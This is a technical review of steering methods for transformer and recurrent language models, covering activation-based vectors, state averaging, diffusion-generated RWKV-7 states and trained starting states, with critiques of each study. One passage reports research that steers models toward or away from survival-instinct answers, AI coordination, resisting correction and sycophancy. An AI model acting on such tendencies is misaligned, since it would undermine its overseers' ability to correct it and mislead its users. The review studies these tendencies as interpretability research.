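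The researchers tested this on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 20 targets were 11 everyday subjects such as coffee, seven styles such as angry or full of emoji, and two behaviors, refusing to answer and talking nonsense. The models answered general questions like "What supports creativity?", and a model judge counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable. The researchers varied which activations went into the vector and kept everything else the same. For the emoji target, they recorded activations from an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, from the same text with an emoji-filled answer added, or from the answer alone. Each time, they used either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.

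| Text | Activation used | All targets, three models | Style, Gemma | Subject, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | **47.6%** | 93.4% | 70.9% |
| Instruction and question | Average | 33.3% | 95.4% | 61.1% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 24.8% | 69.0% | **84.7%** |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average | 42.6% | **96.9%** | 74.2% |
| Answer only | Last token | 21.6% | 78.9% | 31.4% |
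| Answer only | Average | 19.8% | 67.0% | 18.5% |

The first column of percentages averages over several ways of computing a vector and gives refusal and nonsense half the weight. The two Gemma columns cover only difference-in-means on Gemma-2-9B. Averaging over answers alone, which is closest to Konen and colleagues' method, did worst overall. On Gemma, it still produced the right style two-thirds of the time, but seldom the right subject. The best vectors for subjects on Gemma came from the last token after an answer, which is an exception to the theory.

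Steering vectors worked better when they came from prompts that stop just before the target. For the subject "dog", Ye and colleagues gave the model an instruction to write about dogs, three example answers that mention a dog, and the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They used the activation at "my". Vectors from such prompts succeeded 62.5% of the time on Gemma, 64.0% on Qwen and 38.9% on Llama, compared with 28.1%, 19.3% and 11.9% for vectors averaged over answers.

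Ye and colleagues argue that vectors from finished answers work because a style continues throughout the answer. Halfway through an angry answer, the model is still preparing to write more angry words, so the average includes some of the useful activations. They tested this on tasks where nothing continues, such as giving the opposite of "big", which is complete once the model writes "small". On these tasks, activations from just before the answer steered far better than averages that included the answer. In another test, they took the vectors averaged over instruction, question and answer, and removed the component along the direction found just before the target. This lowered the success rate on Gemma from 52.1% to 30.5%.

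The gap between vectors from unfinished replies and vectors from answers also held when Ye and colleagues chose layers and strengths on one set of questions and tested on another. But the success rates depend heavily on the judge. With a second judge model, the rate for Llama vectors from unfinished replies rose from 38.9% to 86.2%, and the rate for those from answers rose from 11.9% to 58.9%. Vectors from unfinished replies still did better, but the relative gap was smaller. Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors reached a different conclusion about source texts, though Ye and colleagues note that it covered only a few traits.

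An activation just before the target still contains things that have nothing to do with it. At "I feel less stressed with my", the model is also processing a question about stress and getting ready for a noun. Tail subtraction removes this. The researchers run the model a second time on the final question and unfinished reply alone (the tail), without the instruction and examples, and subtract:

v = average of [h(instruction + examples + tail) − h(tail)]

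On Gemma and Qwen, the activations with and without the instruction and examples were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.77 and 0.82 (1 means the same direction). Most of what the subtraction removes is therefore shared context. The usual contrast, with neutral prompts that have their own questions and endings, removes it less precisely. The gains were large:

| Success rate | No subtraction | Minus neutral prompts | Minus the same tail |
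|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | **86.3%** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | **54.6%** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | **72.5%** |

Like Activation Addition, this method uses the difference between two prompts, but here the prompts end in the same words and only one includes an instruction. The method therefore needs an instruction and a point where the behaviour is about to begin. That point is obvious for "Mention a dog", but it may not be for a person's habitual sentence rhythm. Ye and colleagues did not test personal writing styles.

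## Averaging and shifting the states of recurrent models

A recurrent model's state stays the same size however much text the model has read, so one can average two states element by element, or add a vector to one, and let the model continue from the result. Transformer caches are harder to combine because they grow with the text. Jafari, Bergen and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models*, padded ten documents to equal length, averaged their key-value caches in Llama 3 8B and asked questions about the documents. The model gave the exact answer 0.53% of the time, compared with 48.5% when it read the ten documents one after another, although both versions were fine-tuned on the same amount of data.

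### Averaging states from the same task

In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) tried averaging the states of Mamba-2.8B, a 64-layer model, without fine-tuning it. They used simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite, its plural or its French translation. For each task, the model read a list of solved examples ("Egypt → Cairo", "Poland → Warsaw"), and the researchers saved the resulting state. A model that starts from such a state and reads "Kenya →" should answer "Nairobi", as if the examples were in its prompt.

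Pióro and colleagues first checked whether a task can be identified from its state. They made 12 states per task, each from 16 examples, and plotted them in two dimensions. States from the same task formed clusters, and so did states from lists with shuffled answers, which had no rule to learn. They take the clusters as a sign that the task is easy to identify from the state. But a shuffled list of countries and capitals still consists of countries and capitals, so the clusters may partly reflect what kind of words the model had read. The clusters were also much clearer with t-SNE, a plotting method that emphasises close neighbours, than with a plain linear projection.

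Next, they built a library of ten states per task, each from 32 examples. For each new state, they looked for the library state that pointed in the most similar direction at layer 32. A new state made from two examples reliably matched a library state from the right task, and for some tasks one example was enough.

To test averaging, the researchers divided 32 examples into equal groups, made a state from each group and took the mean. Averaging 32 one-example states worked poorly, but averaging eight four-example states was as accurate as reading all the examples in one go, or slightly more accurate. In another test, the model read a few examples, and the researchers averaged its state with the closest one from the library. This also raised accuracy, mainly when the model had seen few examples.

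In these tests, the averaged states all came from the same task, so they had a lot in common that averaging could reinforce. One could similarly average the states produced by many texts in one author's style, but Pióro and colleagues tested only tasks with short, checkable answers.

### Why mixing is exact for one layer but not for a stack

There is a mathematical reason to expect states to combine. A single recurrent layer of this kind follows the rule

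h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here h is the state, x_t is the input at step t, A_t is the decay and B_t scales the input. Each step shrinks the old state and adds something that does not depend on it. If a text has T tokens and someone cuts it after token k, the first part's contribution therefore just shrinks at every later step:

state(whole) = state(second part) + (A_(k+1) × … × A_T) × state(first part)

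Both states on the right start from zero, so the model can read the two parts separately. The decays come from the second part because the first part's state would have passed through them if the model had read the parts in order. Pióro and colleagues call this A-decay mixing. A plainer name is decay-weighted mixing.

Suppose that the decay is always 0.5 and the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that h_t = 0.5h_(t−1) + x_t. The first half gives 1 and then 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5. The second half, read from zero, gives 3 and then 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 5.5. Reading all four inputs in order gives 1, 2.5, 4.25 and finally 6.125. Decay-weighted mixing gets the same result from the two halves:

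5.5 + 0.5² × 2.5 = 6.125

Plain averaging gives (2.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 4 whichever half comes first. Decay-weighted mixing with the halves swapped gives 3.875, the state the layer would reach after reading 3, 4, 1, 2.

Real models stack many layers, and there the formula breaks down. Add a second layer that follows the same rule but takes the first layer's state as its input, g_t = 0.5g_(t−1) + h_t:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
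|---|---|---|
| First half alone | 2.5 | 3 |
| Second half alone | 5.5 | 7 |
| Plain average | 4 | 5 |
| Decay-weighted mix | 6.125 | 7.75 |
| Whole sequence | 6.125 | **9** |

When the first layer processes the second half from a zero state, it passes 3 and 5.5 to the second layer instead of 4.25 and 6.125. The second layer therefore processes inputs that are too small, and mixing the final states afterwards doesn't correct this. In Mamba, the decay also depends on the input, so the higher layers would use the wrong decays too.

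To measure how much this matters, Pióro and colleagues cut 10,000 news sequences into three chunks of 100 tokens each and tested how well Mamba predicted the third chunk from different starting states. Reading the first two chunks in order worked best. Decay-weighted mixing came second, ahead of plain averaging and reading only the second chunk.

In *PICASO*, Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025) compared the same methods on Mamba-2 2.7B, using passages that a search system had retrieved. They also tried averaging the decay-weighted mixes over several orders of the passages, because search results have no natural order. In the example above, this would average 6.125 and 3.875 to give 5. The first column of results shows how much the passages reduced the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text. The second shows the error itself on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and answers.

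| Starting state | Wikipedia: reduction in error | MS MARCO: error |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | – | 2.42 |
| Plain average | 8.5% | 2.04 |
| Decay-weighted mix | 9.2% | 1.56 |
| Decay-weighted mix, averaged over orders | 10.1% | 1.52 |
| Reading the passages in full | **11.1%** | **1.42** |

Plain averaging gave most of the benefit on Wikipedia but a much smaller share on MS MARCO. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging works best on states that are close together. Their plots show that mixes of the same passages in different orders are closer together than the states of separate passages.

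A lower prediction error does not show which information the state retains. Jafari and colleagues tested retention of facts directly by asking Mamba-2 8B questions that required two of five documents. Without fine-tuning, exact answers fell from 8.5% when the model read the documents one after another to 2.6% when it started from their averaged states. After fine-tuning with averaged states, the score was 47.8%, although some of that gain probably came from training on the question format. None of these studies measured style, but averaging might preserve it better than facts, since a style shows in most sentences of a text and a fact may appear only once.

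### Continuing a count in French

Pióro and colleagues also mixed states from different tasks by taking a weighted average of one state from counting in English ("one → two → …", up to "fourteen →") and one from English–French word pairs. Starting from this average, Mamba continued with "quinze", French for fifteen. The next number apparently came from the counting state and the switch to French from the translation state.

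This result is the closest *State Soup* comes to taking content from one state and manner from another. It needed hand-set weights, and the paper does not measure the effect systematically. The researchers mention a few successes of this kind but describe only this one, and they don't report how many other combinations failed. A single word also can't show whether a longer text would be coherent. The weights can change gradually, but the next word has to be either "fifteen" or "quinze", so the output must switch abruptly at some point.

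### Shifting a state with a contrast vector

One can also shift a single state in a chosen direction. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested this on Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B, after fine-tuning both on chat data. For comparison, they steered the activations of two transformers of similar size, BTLM-3B and Llama-2-7B-chat.

The researchers built their vectors from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, accepting correction, hallucination, preferring immediate rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. They computed a difference-in-means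 vector from the activations at that letter, and a second one in the same way from the recurrent state.

The published version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), explains that Mamba has two such states in each layer, one for its main recurrence and one for a small module that combines neighbouring tokens. RWKV-v5 has a grid of numbers for each head.

Adding the activation vectors had modest effects. The largest in Mamba was a 0.15 change in the probability of a survival-instinct answer, and the largest in BTLM was 0.2, for hallucination. Steering barely changed several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For some behaviours, RWKV-v5 responded less than Llama but more predictably. Llama's response sometimes reversed as the strength grew. These figures somewhat overstate the method's effect, because they use whichever layer gave the largest effect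 at each strength.

Adding the state vector also changed the answers in both recurrent models. Adding the activation and state vectors together usually had a slightly larger effect than adding one, but always less than the sum of their separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination slightly weakened the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that because the model computes its state from the activations, the activation vector already changes the state and leaves less for the state vector to add.

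A model's choice between A and B is weak evidence of how it writes, so the researchers also asked RWKV-v5 to "Tell me a story about dogs" and added a state vector once, at the last token before the reply. They computed each vector from a single pair of instructions, for example by subtracting the state for "Write in English." from the state for "Use French."

| Vector | Strength | What the model wrote |
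|---|---|---|
| French − English | 0.5 | A simple story in French about a dog called Harry |
| Hate − love | 1 | A story about sullen dogs with charred fur |
| Love − hate | 1 | A story in which a family learns that love is magical |
| Aggressive lecture − friendliness | 1 | A speech by a dog who wants some peace from "little chumps" |
| Formal − casual language | 2 | A florid legend about a realm ruled by a blend of dog and man |
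| Formal − casual language | −2 | A cheerful story about a boy and his two dogs |
| Text message − novel | 1 | An excited message about new AirPods, tagged "#happydog" |
| Text message − novel | 2 | "U ok?" |

Most of these match the intended language, mood or format, which is impressive for one addition made from one pair of instructions. But with the text-message vector, the output was no longer a story at strength 1 and no longer mentioned the dogs at strength 2. The formal-language vector produced mock-medieval fantasy, and the opposite vector produced an ordinary children's story that is not especially casual. Harry eats his chips "with a screen" in the bowl, but the unsteered story was muddled too, so the vector may not have caused this slip.

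These are selected samples, with no success rate and no comparison with putting "Use French" in the prompt. They also do not show how long the edit itself affects the reply, since the French words already written may keep the rest in French.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, ran larger tests, but on single words. They estimated which direction in the state makes each word more likely to appear later. They then gave the model prompts that call for a member of some category, such as a country, and pushed the state away from the model's own answer ("Canada") towards one to which it gave a low probability ("Brazil"). They made this edit at every prompt token, in the middle half of the layers. On Mamba-2, editing the state alone put the target among the five likeliest next tokens in 258 of 335 trials, and the reverse edit never did. When they limited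 each edit to a small fixed fraction of the state's size, it succeeded in only 49 trials, although it moved the target up the ranking in 332. Editing the state and the residual stream together succeeded in 333.

Getting a model to name a concept is easier than getting it to use that concept in an answer. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for the scientist's first name, the correct answer becomes "Isaac". Wang and Reid found that edited models often answered with the new concept itself, in this case "Newton". On Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 such questions, while editing both the state and the residual stream gave it in none. The two edits can evidently interfere with each other, as they did for survival instinct in Paulo and colleagues' tests. In topic control, a strong edit may make the model produce the topic word without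 writing a text that fits the topic.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, scaled activations instead of adding a vector. In Mamba and related models, they looked for a layer where information seemed to get stuck and multiplied selected activations there by 2 or 5. Scores rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. These benchmarks measure task accuracy, so they do not show whether scaling can control style. The closest to a test of style is IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The paper claims a 17.5% gain on IFEval, but its breakdown lists Mamba at 72.5% both with and without steering.

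### Starting from unfamiliar states

Liu and colleagues think that mixed states do worse than full reading because no sequence of tokens produces them, so none appeared in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) studies a related problem, in which recurrent models often predict badly on texts longer than those they trained on. Mamba-2's training texts were 2,048 tokens long and always began from a state of zeros. On longer texts the state keeps changing, and in the smallest version its numbers are spread almost twice as widely at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that the model fails on longer texts because it has never learned to work with such states.

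Decay should make a starting state's contribution fade, but in large models it doesn't always fade as expected. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared Mamba-2's predictions at token 8,192 with and without the earliest part of the text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, removing even the first tokens changed the predictions substantially. An early influence can therefore last for thousands of tokens, though in this case the lasting influence was a fault that made predictions worse.

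They then trained three sizes of Mamba-2 with different starting states for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training. After this training, they tested the models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, starting from a state of all zeros.

| Starting states during the extra training | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still failed | Still failed |
| Noise with the mean and spread of real states | Much better | Much better | Still failed |
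| Final states of other texts (State Passing) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

A fourth method, which cuts a long text into chunks and starts each chunk from the previous one's final state, worked about as well as State Passing. The researchers think the other methods failed because the numbers in a real state depend on one another, and noise drawn separately for each number lacks these dependencies. They expect the dependencies to be stronger in larger models. Subramani and colleagues' random vectors for GPT-2 had a similar problem.

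Buitrago Ruiz and Gu briefly mention the result most relevant to steering. When they used noise as the starting state at test time, predictions for the first tokens became significantly worse. Errors there matter because a reply's opening words do a lot to set its style. However, noise is a much cruder starting point than the average of two real states, and the gains from averaging in *State Soup* and *PICASO* show that a model can make some use of states that did not occur in its training.

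Fine-tuning can help a model use mixed states. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2 on them, its error on MS MARCO was 0.65 whether it started from a mixed state or read the passages in full. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, though, which steering normally avoids. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and find better states. This can be done by training a starting state directly or, as in *DREAMSTATE* (2026), by using a diffusion model (a network that turns noise into realistic examples) to learn what valid states look like.

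## Generating and blending starting states in RWKV-7

In *DREAMSTATE*, a short paper from January 2026, Liu Xiao trained a network on real RWKV-7 states to generate a starting state from a text description. The network can also blend two descriptions into one state. Liu Xiao reports that blended states gave more creative and coherent text, but the only evidence is one short passage.

### How RWKV-7 updates its state

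At every token, RWKV-7 computes five vectors for each head and uses them to update the head's grid of numbers, S:

new S = S(diag(w) − κ̂ᵀ(a ⊙ κ̂)) + vᵀk̃

Here diag(w) multiplies each column of the grid by its own number, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and vᵀk̃ is the same kind of value × key grid that Mamba-2 adds.

| Symbol | Name | Role |
|---|---|---|
| w | Decay | Shrinks each column, by a factor between 0.545 and 1 |
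| κ̂ | Removal key | Sets where to erase |
| a | In-context learning rate | Sets how much to erase, from 0 to 1 |
| v | Value | The new content |
| k̃ | Replacement key | Sets where to write the new content |

Peng and colleagues describe this as three operations: shrink the state, remove part of the old value under the current key, and add the new value. Suppose that a grid has only two columns and that both keys point entirely at column 1. The decay is 0.9, a is 0.5 and the new value is (1, 3):

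| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old state | (4, 0) | (2, 6) |
| Shrink both columns to 0.9 of their size | (3.6, 0) | (1.8, 5.4) |
| Remove half of the old value in column 1 | (1.6, 0) | (1.8, 5.4) |
| Add the new value to column 1 | (2.6, 3) | (1.8, 5.4) |

The rule also shows what a starting state does. If G₁ stands for the expression in brackets at the first token, G₂ for the same expression at the second, and so on, then after t tokens

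S = S₀G₁G₂…G_t + everything the tokens have added

Normally S₀ is zero, so the first term vanishes. Loading a starting state makes this term nonzero, and every later token then shrinks or partly erases it. Decay can remove at most 45.5% of a column per token. At that rate, about 0.2% of the column would remain after ten tokens, but the model can also keep a column's decay factor close to 1, which preserves the column for much longer.

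When the model reads from the grid, it rescales each head's result to a standard size, so doubling the whole state changes almost nothing. The size of the starting state still matters, because doubling it alone makes it larger relative to what the next tokens add.

### Turning a description into a state

Liu Xiao used the 0.1-billion-parameter RWKV-7, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its grids hold 589,824 numbers in total, and the saved vectors of the previous token add 18,432. *DREAMSTATE* models the 49,152 numbers in the grids of a single layer.

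The generator is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training it involves four steps:

1. Run RWKV-7 over a text and save the layer's final state, along with an embedding of the text (a vector that summarises its meaning).
2. Mix the state with random noise.
3. Give the network the noisy state, the noise level and the embedding, and have it guess the noise.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error of the guess.

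The mixture in step 2 is

noisy state = √ᾱ × state + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

where ᾱ sets the noise level. At ᾱ = 1 there is no noise, and near zero there is hardly anything else. Take one entry of a state, 2, and mix it with noise of −1 at ᾱ = 0.64. The result is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1. If the network guesses the noise correctly, one can solve for the original entry: (1 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 2. If it guesses −0.5, the answer comes out as 1.625.

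Generating a state starts with pure noise and the embedding of a description. The network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat until a state is left. Because the network processes all the entries together, it can learn the dependencies between them that the noise states tried on Mamba-2 lacked.

A perfect generator would return the state that the model reaches by reading the description, so using it would amount to ordinary prompting. An imperfect one returns something like the state of a similar text. Generating a state from one description therefore mainly tests the generator, and any new kind of control has to come from blending.

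### Blending the noise instead of the states

For the blend, Liu Xiao used the prompts "I need an interesting story on perseverance" and "A story about a desert facing climate change." *DREAMSTATE* interpolates between the two initial noise vectors and uses the diffusion model to turn the result into a state, instead of averaging the two finished states.

This could help if real states occupy only a small part of the available space. For example, if states had two entries and every real one lay on a circle of radius 1, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be (0.5, 0.5). That point is inside the circle, so no text would produce that state. A diffusion model trained on the circle would learn to turn any noise into a point on it. Blended noise might produce (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two states along the circle, but it might also produce (1, 0) again, since nothing forces the result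 to be a mix of the two.

The method has a precedent in image generation. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) blended the starting noise of two pictures and got pictures that changed smoothly from one to the other. Their sampler, DDIM, is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the picture. The older DDPM sampler adds fresh noise at every step, and they note that the same starting noise then leads to very different pictures. *DREAMSTATE* cites the DDPM framework but does not name a sampler. If it used DDPM's, blending the starting noise would have had little lasting effect.

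A more basic difficulty is that the noise is random, so it contains nothing about perseverance or deserts. Song and colleagues used no text description in their experiments, so everything in the picture had to come from the noise. Here the subject comes from the embedding, and the noise determines only what the description leaves unspecified. Liu Xiao does not explain which embedding the network received while it denoised the blend. If it received only the perseverance embedding, a desert could appear only by chance, and if it received only the desert embedding, the result would be an ordinary generated state for the desert prompt. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (Landolsi and Kahl, 2025) summarises earlier work on blending images, which interpolated the text embeddings as well as the noise. If Liu Xiao did the same, most of the blending probably came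 from the embeddings.

The way two noise vectors are blended also affects the result. A random noise vector with L entries has a length close to √L, about 222 for one layer's state. The average of two independent ones is only about 157 long, and the network was not trained to start denoising from noise that short. Landolsi and Kahl report that averaging noise this way in image generation produces washed-out pictures with little detail. The usual remedy is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that in high dimensions this keeps the blend distributed like ordinary noise, while straight-line interpolation does not. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the spherical midpoint is their sum divided by √2 instead of 2. *DREAMSTATE* does not specify which interpolation method it used.

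Blending many texts, such as fifty essays by one author, would be harder still. One would first have to run the diffusion process backwards to find the noise for each essay's state. Landolsi and Kahl did this with photographs and found a small bias shared by the noise from many of them. Averaging N noise vectors and rescaling the average to the original length magnifies a shared bias by a factor of about √N, or about seven for fifty texts. Their blends of many tree-frog photographs broke down even after they corrected the length.

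### Clusters of personas

Liu Xiao first checked whether RWKV-7's states have any structure to learn. This involved running the model on prompts that each set up a persona, such as a Linux terminal, a nutritionist or a storyteller, and plotting the resulting states with t-SNE. The states for technical personas clustered separately from those for creative ones.

Some prompts for similar personas also share wording. The Linux terminal and JavaScript console prompts both contain the words "I will type commands and you will reply with what the", and the storyteller and novelist prompts both ask for captivating stories. This overlap would make their states similar even if the model had no general representation of a technical or creative role. Rewording each prompt in several ways, and using the same wording for different personas, would separate the effect of wording from the effect of role.

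A t-SNE plot is also a poor guide to how distinct the groups are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that any clustered t-SNE plot could come from well-separated data or from data with almost no separation, because t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. Suppose two states are 1 apart if their personas belong to the same category and 3 apart otherwise. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to both gives distances of about 10.05 and 10.44, which are nearly equal, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same plot.

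A direct measure such as the silhouette score would show the difference. For each point, it takes the average distance to the nearest other group, subtracts the average distance to the point's own group and divides by the larger of the two. In this example it falls from 0.67 to 0.04. The problem could realistically occur with model states, because distances in data with thousands of dimensions are often nearly equal.

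Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so the persona plot is still some evidence that a state's nearest neighbours tend to come from the same category. But the plot shows only real states. *DREAMSTATE* does not include a plot of generated states next to real ones, which would have been a first check on the generator.

### Three short continuations

For the writing test, Liu Xiao asked RWKV-7 to act as a storyteller and tell a story about perseverance. The results consist of one continuation from each of three starting states:

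| Starting state | What the model wrote | Liu Xiao's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real state from a generic text | "Can you give me an example?", then advice on speaking naturally to children and adults | Talks about storytelling and tells no story |
| Generated from the storyteller prompt | Advice on "how to create fun ideas", then a plan for a game with music | Has the storyteller's manner but not the theme |
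| Blended | "Can you give me some examples?", then a sentence that imagines the desert as a painting and notes how it has changed over time | Successful, a creative metaphor for perseverance |

The verdict on the generated state is too favorable. Its text has no characters or events, and its advice on creative games sounds hardly more like a storyteller than the baseline's advice on addressing an audience does.

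The blended text is the most interesting of the three because it at least has a line that could open a story. The starting state probably did carry a topic into the output, since "desert" is unlikely to appear by chance. But the desert comes from the second prompt, which was about climate change, and the remark about change most likely does too. The quoted passage doesn't show anyone persevering. A state generated from the second prompt alone might have produced the same sentence, and Liu Xiao does not report trying one.

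The comparison has other gaps. The generated state and the blend came from differently worded prompts, so they differed in more than blending. Each was sampled only once, with no scores or blind raters, so chance could explain the whole difference. The most important omission is a continuation from the real state of the storyteller prompt, which would have shown what ordinary prompting achieves. Ordinary prompting might not have achieved much with a model this small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Peng and colleagues report 25.4% for a 0.1-billion-parameter RWKV-7, about what guessing would give, and 55.0% for the 2.9-billion version.

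It is also unclear what the other eleven layers held when generation began. If they started at zero, the model's full state was one that no text produces, even if the generated layer was realistic. If they held the real state produced by the storyteller prompt, much of the steering was ordinary prompting.

One layer's state is probably large enough to hold a topic. In a recall test by Peng and colleagues, a small RWKV-7 trained for the task stored about half a bit per number in its state. At that rate, the layer's 49,152 numbers could hold some 3,400 bytes, far more than either story prompt needs. But the later layers might not use a topic supplied to only one layer.

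Liu Xiao adds that giving the initial noise a particular structure can make the text more repetitive or more chaotic, but gives no examples. Oversteering also produces repetitive and chaotic text, so this effect may be a sign of damaged states rather than a way to control style. The rest of the paper uses a diffusion model to generate some of RWKV's weights, and reports only that the training was stable.

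### Fuller tests on a transformer

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, built a related generator for two Llama models and tested it much more thoroughly. They trained diffusion models on one billion activations from a middle layer. Each activation had 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, far fewer than a layer of RWKV-7's state.

The first test compared generated activations with real ones. It used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages of two collections and how their numbers vary together. Lower values mean a closer match. For the smaller Llama, 50,000 generated activations scored between 0.53 and 0.68, depending on the size of the generator. Two sets of real activations scored 0.22 against each other, so the generated ones were close but still distinguishable.

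Luo and colleagues next tested whether Llama could use the generator's output. They mixed real activations with noise, had the generator remove the noise, and put the results back into the larger Llama. This raised Llama's prediction error by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a small number of features.

To steer the model, they added a steering vector in the usual way, mixed the result half and half with noise, and let the generator remove the noise in 20 steps, rather than generating activations from descriptions. This is meant to keep the steering vector's meaning while making the activation look normal again. When they steered towards scientific testing methods without adding and removing noise, the model got stuck repeating "the determination of the method for". With it, the model wrote a complete sentence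 about following official testing methods.

Luo and colleagues used a model to score outputs for 500 steering directions and reported confidence intervals. At a given level of fluency, the clean-up step generally made the target concept stronger in the output. The quality could still be poor. In their printed examples of an "evil" persona, the versions with and without clean-up both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency.

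The same procedure might suit RWKV-7 better than blending noise. One could average the real states of two prompts, add a moderate amount of noise and use a diffusion model to denoise the result. The average would already contain something from both prompts, so the subject matter would not have to come from random noise.

### An experiment that would settle the claim

Liu Xiao has published the code, so a proper test should be feasible. It would need a model that can write a story when asked, such as the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7, and perhaps fifty pairs, each with a theme and a setting. For each pair, the model would start from each of the states below and receive the same request, "Tell me a story", which names neither the theme nor the setting.

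| Starting state | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Real state of a prompt asking for both, such as perseverance in a desert | How well ordinary prompting works |
| Generated from the theme alone, and from the setting alone | Whether one description accounts for the result |
| Generated from one description of both | Whether blending is needed at all |
| Plain average of the two real states | Whether the generator improves on simple averaging |
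| Average of the two real states, cleaned up by the generator | Whether making an average more realistic helps |
| Noise blended, embedding unchanged | What blending the noise contributes |
| Embeddings blended, noise unchanged | What blending the descriptions contributes |

Every condition should replace the same layers and leave the others at zero, with one extra run of the full prompt as a reference. Each state should produce at least twenty stories, and the generated states should come from several draws of noise. Raters should score theme, setting, coherence and creativity without knowing which state a story came from. They should score each separately so that a vivid description of a desert doesn't raise the theme score for perseverance.

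Liu Xiao's claim would be supported if stories from blended noise contained both subjects more often than stories from a plain average, and were at least as coherent. The method would be worth using only if it also beat a prompt that asks for both subjects. If blending the embeddings worked just as well with the noise unchanged, the noise would not be what combines the two ideas.

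## Learning a starting state by training

Training a starting state means adjusting it, with the model's weights fixed, so that the model better predicts examples of the desired output. Young (2026) tried this in *S0 Tuning* on two hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention. With about 48 training examples, accuracy on programming problems rose from 48.8% to 72.2% in one model and from 40.5% to 71.8% in the other.

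### One starting matrix per layer

The first model, Qwen3.5-4B, has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. The recurrent layers update their state by shrinking, erasing and writing, much as RWKV-7 does. Each one's state is 32 grids of 128 × 128 numbers, so a complete starting state, S₀, contains 12.6 million numbers. That is about 0.3% of the model's size, and it fits in a 48-megabyte file.

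The examples came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests. Young had the unmodified model attempt the first 80 problems and kept at most one passing solution for each, which left about 48. The other 84 problems were for testing. Training began with S₀ at zero and changed it to reduce

loss = average of −log p(solution token) + λ × (sum of the squares of S₀'s entries)

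The first term falls as the correct solutions become more likely, and it counts only the solutions' tokens. The second term keeps S₀ small, with λ = 0.0005. Subramani and colleagues fitted their sentence vectors in much the same way, but here one S₀ has to help with every solution, and it is tested on new problems.

The model starts from αS₀, so α sets the steering strength. The best α was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.65 for the second model, Falcon-H1-7B, which runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer. At α = 0.07, Falcon-H1 gained only 8.3 points, and at α = 2 it did worse than with no starting state.

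### Results on code

Young compared S₀ with LoRA, a common low-cost form of fine-tuning that adds small trained corrections to some of the model's weights.

| HumanEval, 84 test problems | Qwen3.5-4B (10 runs) | Falcon-H1-7B (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| LoRA | 61.5% | 71.4% |
| Trained starting state | **72.2%** | **71.8%** |

On Qwen, the trained state solved about nine more problems than LoRA, and its results varied less between runs. But LoRA changed only the 8 attention layers there, while the trained state acted on the 24 recurrent ones. On Falcon-H1, where LoRA also changed the recurrent part, the two methods tied. That comparison may still slightly favour the trained state, because the best score in Young's search for α was the same 71.8%, which suggests that the search used the test problems.

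Young also trained a larger LoRA on Qwen, with as many trainable parameters as S₀. Accuracy fell by 15.5 points on average, which Young attributes to overfitting. But the larger LoRA used the same learning rate and number of steps as the smaller one, so better settings might have helped.

When Young trained a starting state on Qwen's own correct answers, the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 69.4% to 88.5%. With LoRA, the share was 66.7%. The state therefore made Qwen much more likely to find some solutions it had rarely or never found before, rather than only making it more consistent.

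The method needs little data. Training on ten solutions gave an average gain of 25.4 points, though results varied a lot between runs. Training on 25 gave a steadier gain of 22.6 points. The method also doesn't need every layer. In a single run, training only the first 8 recurrent layers gained 23.8 points, compared with 13.1 for the last 8. *DREAMSTATE* generated the state of only one layer, so its choice of layer may have mattered.

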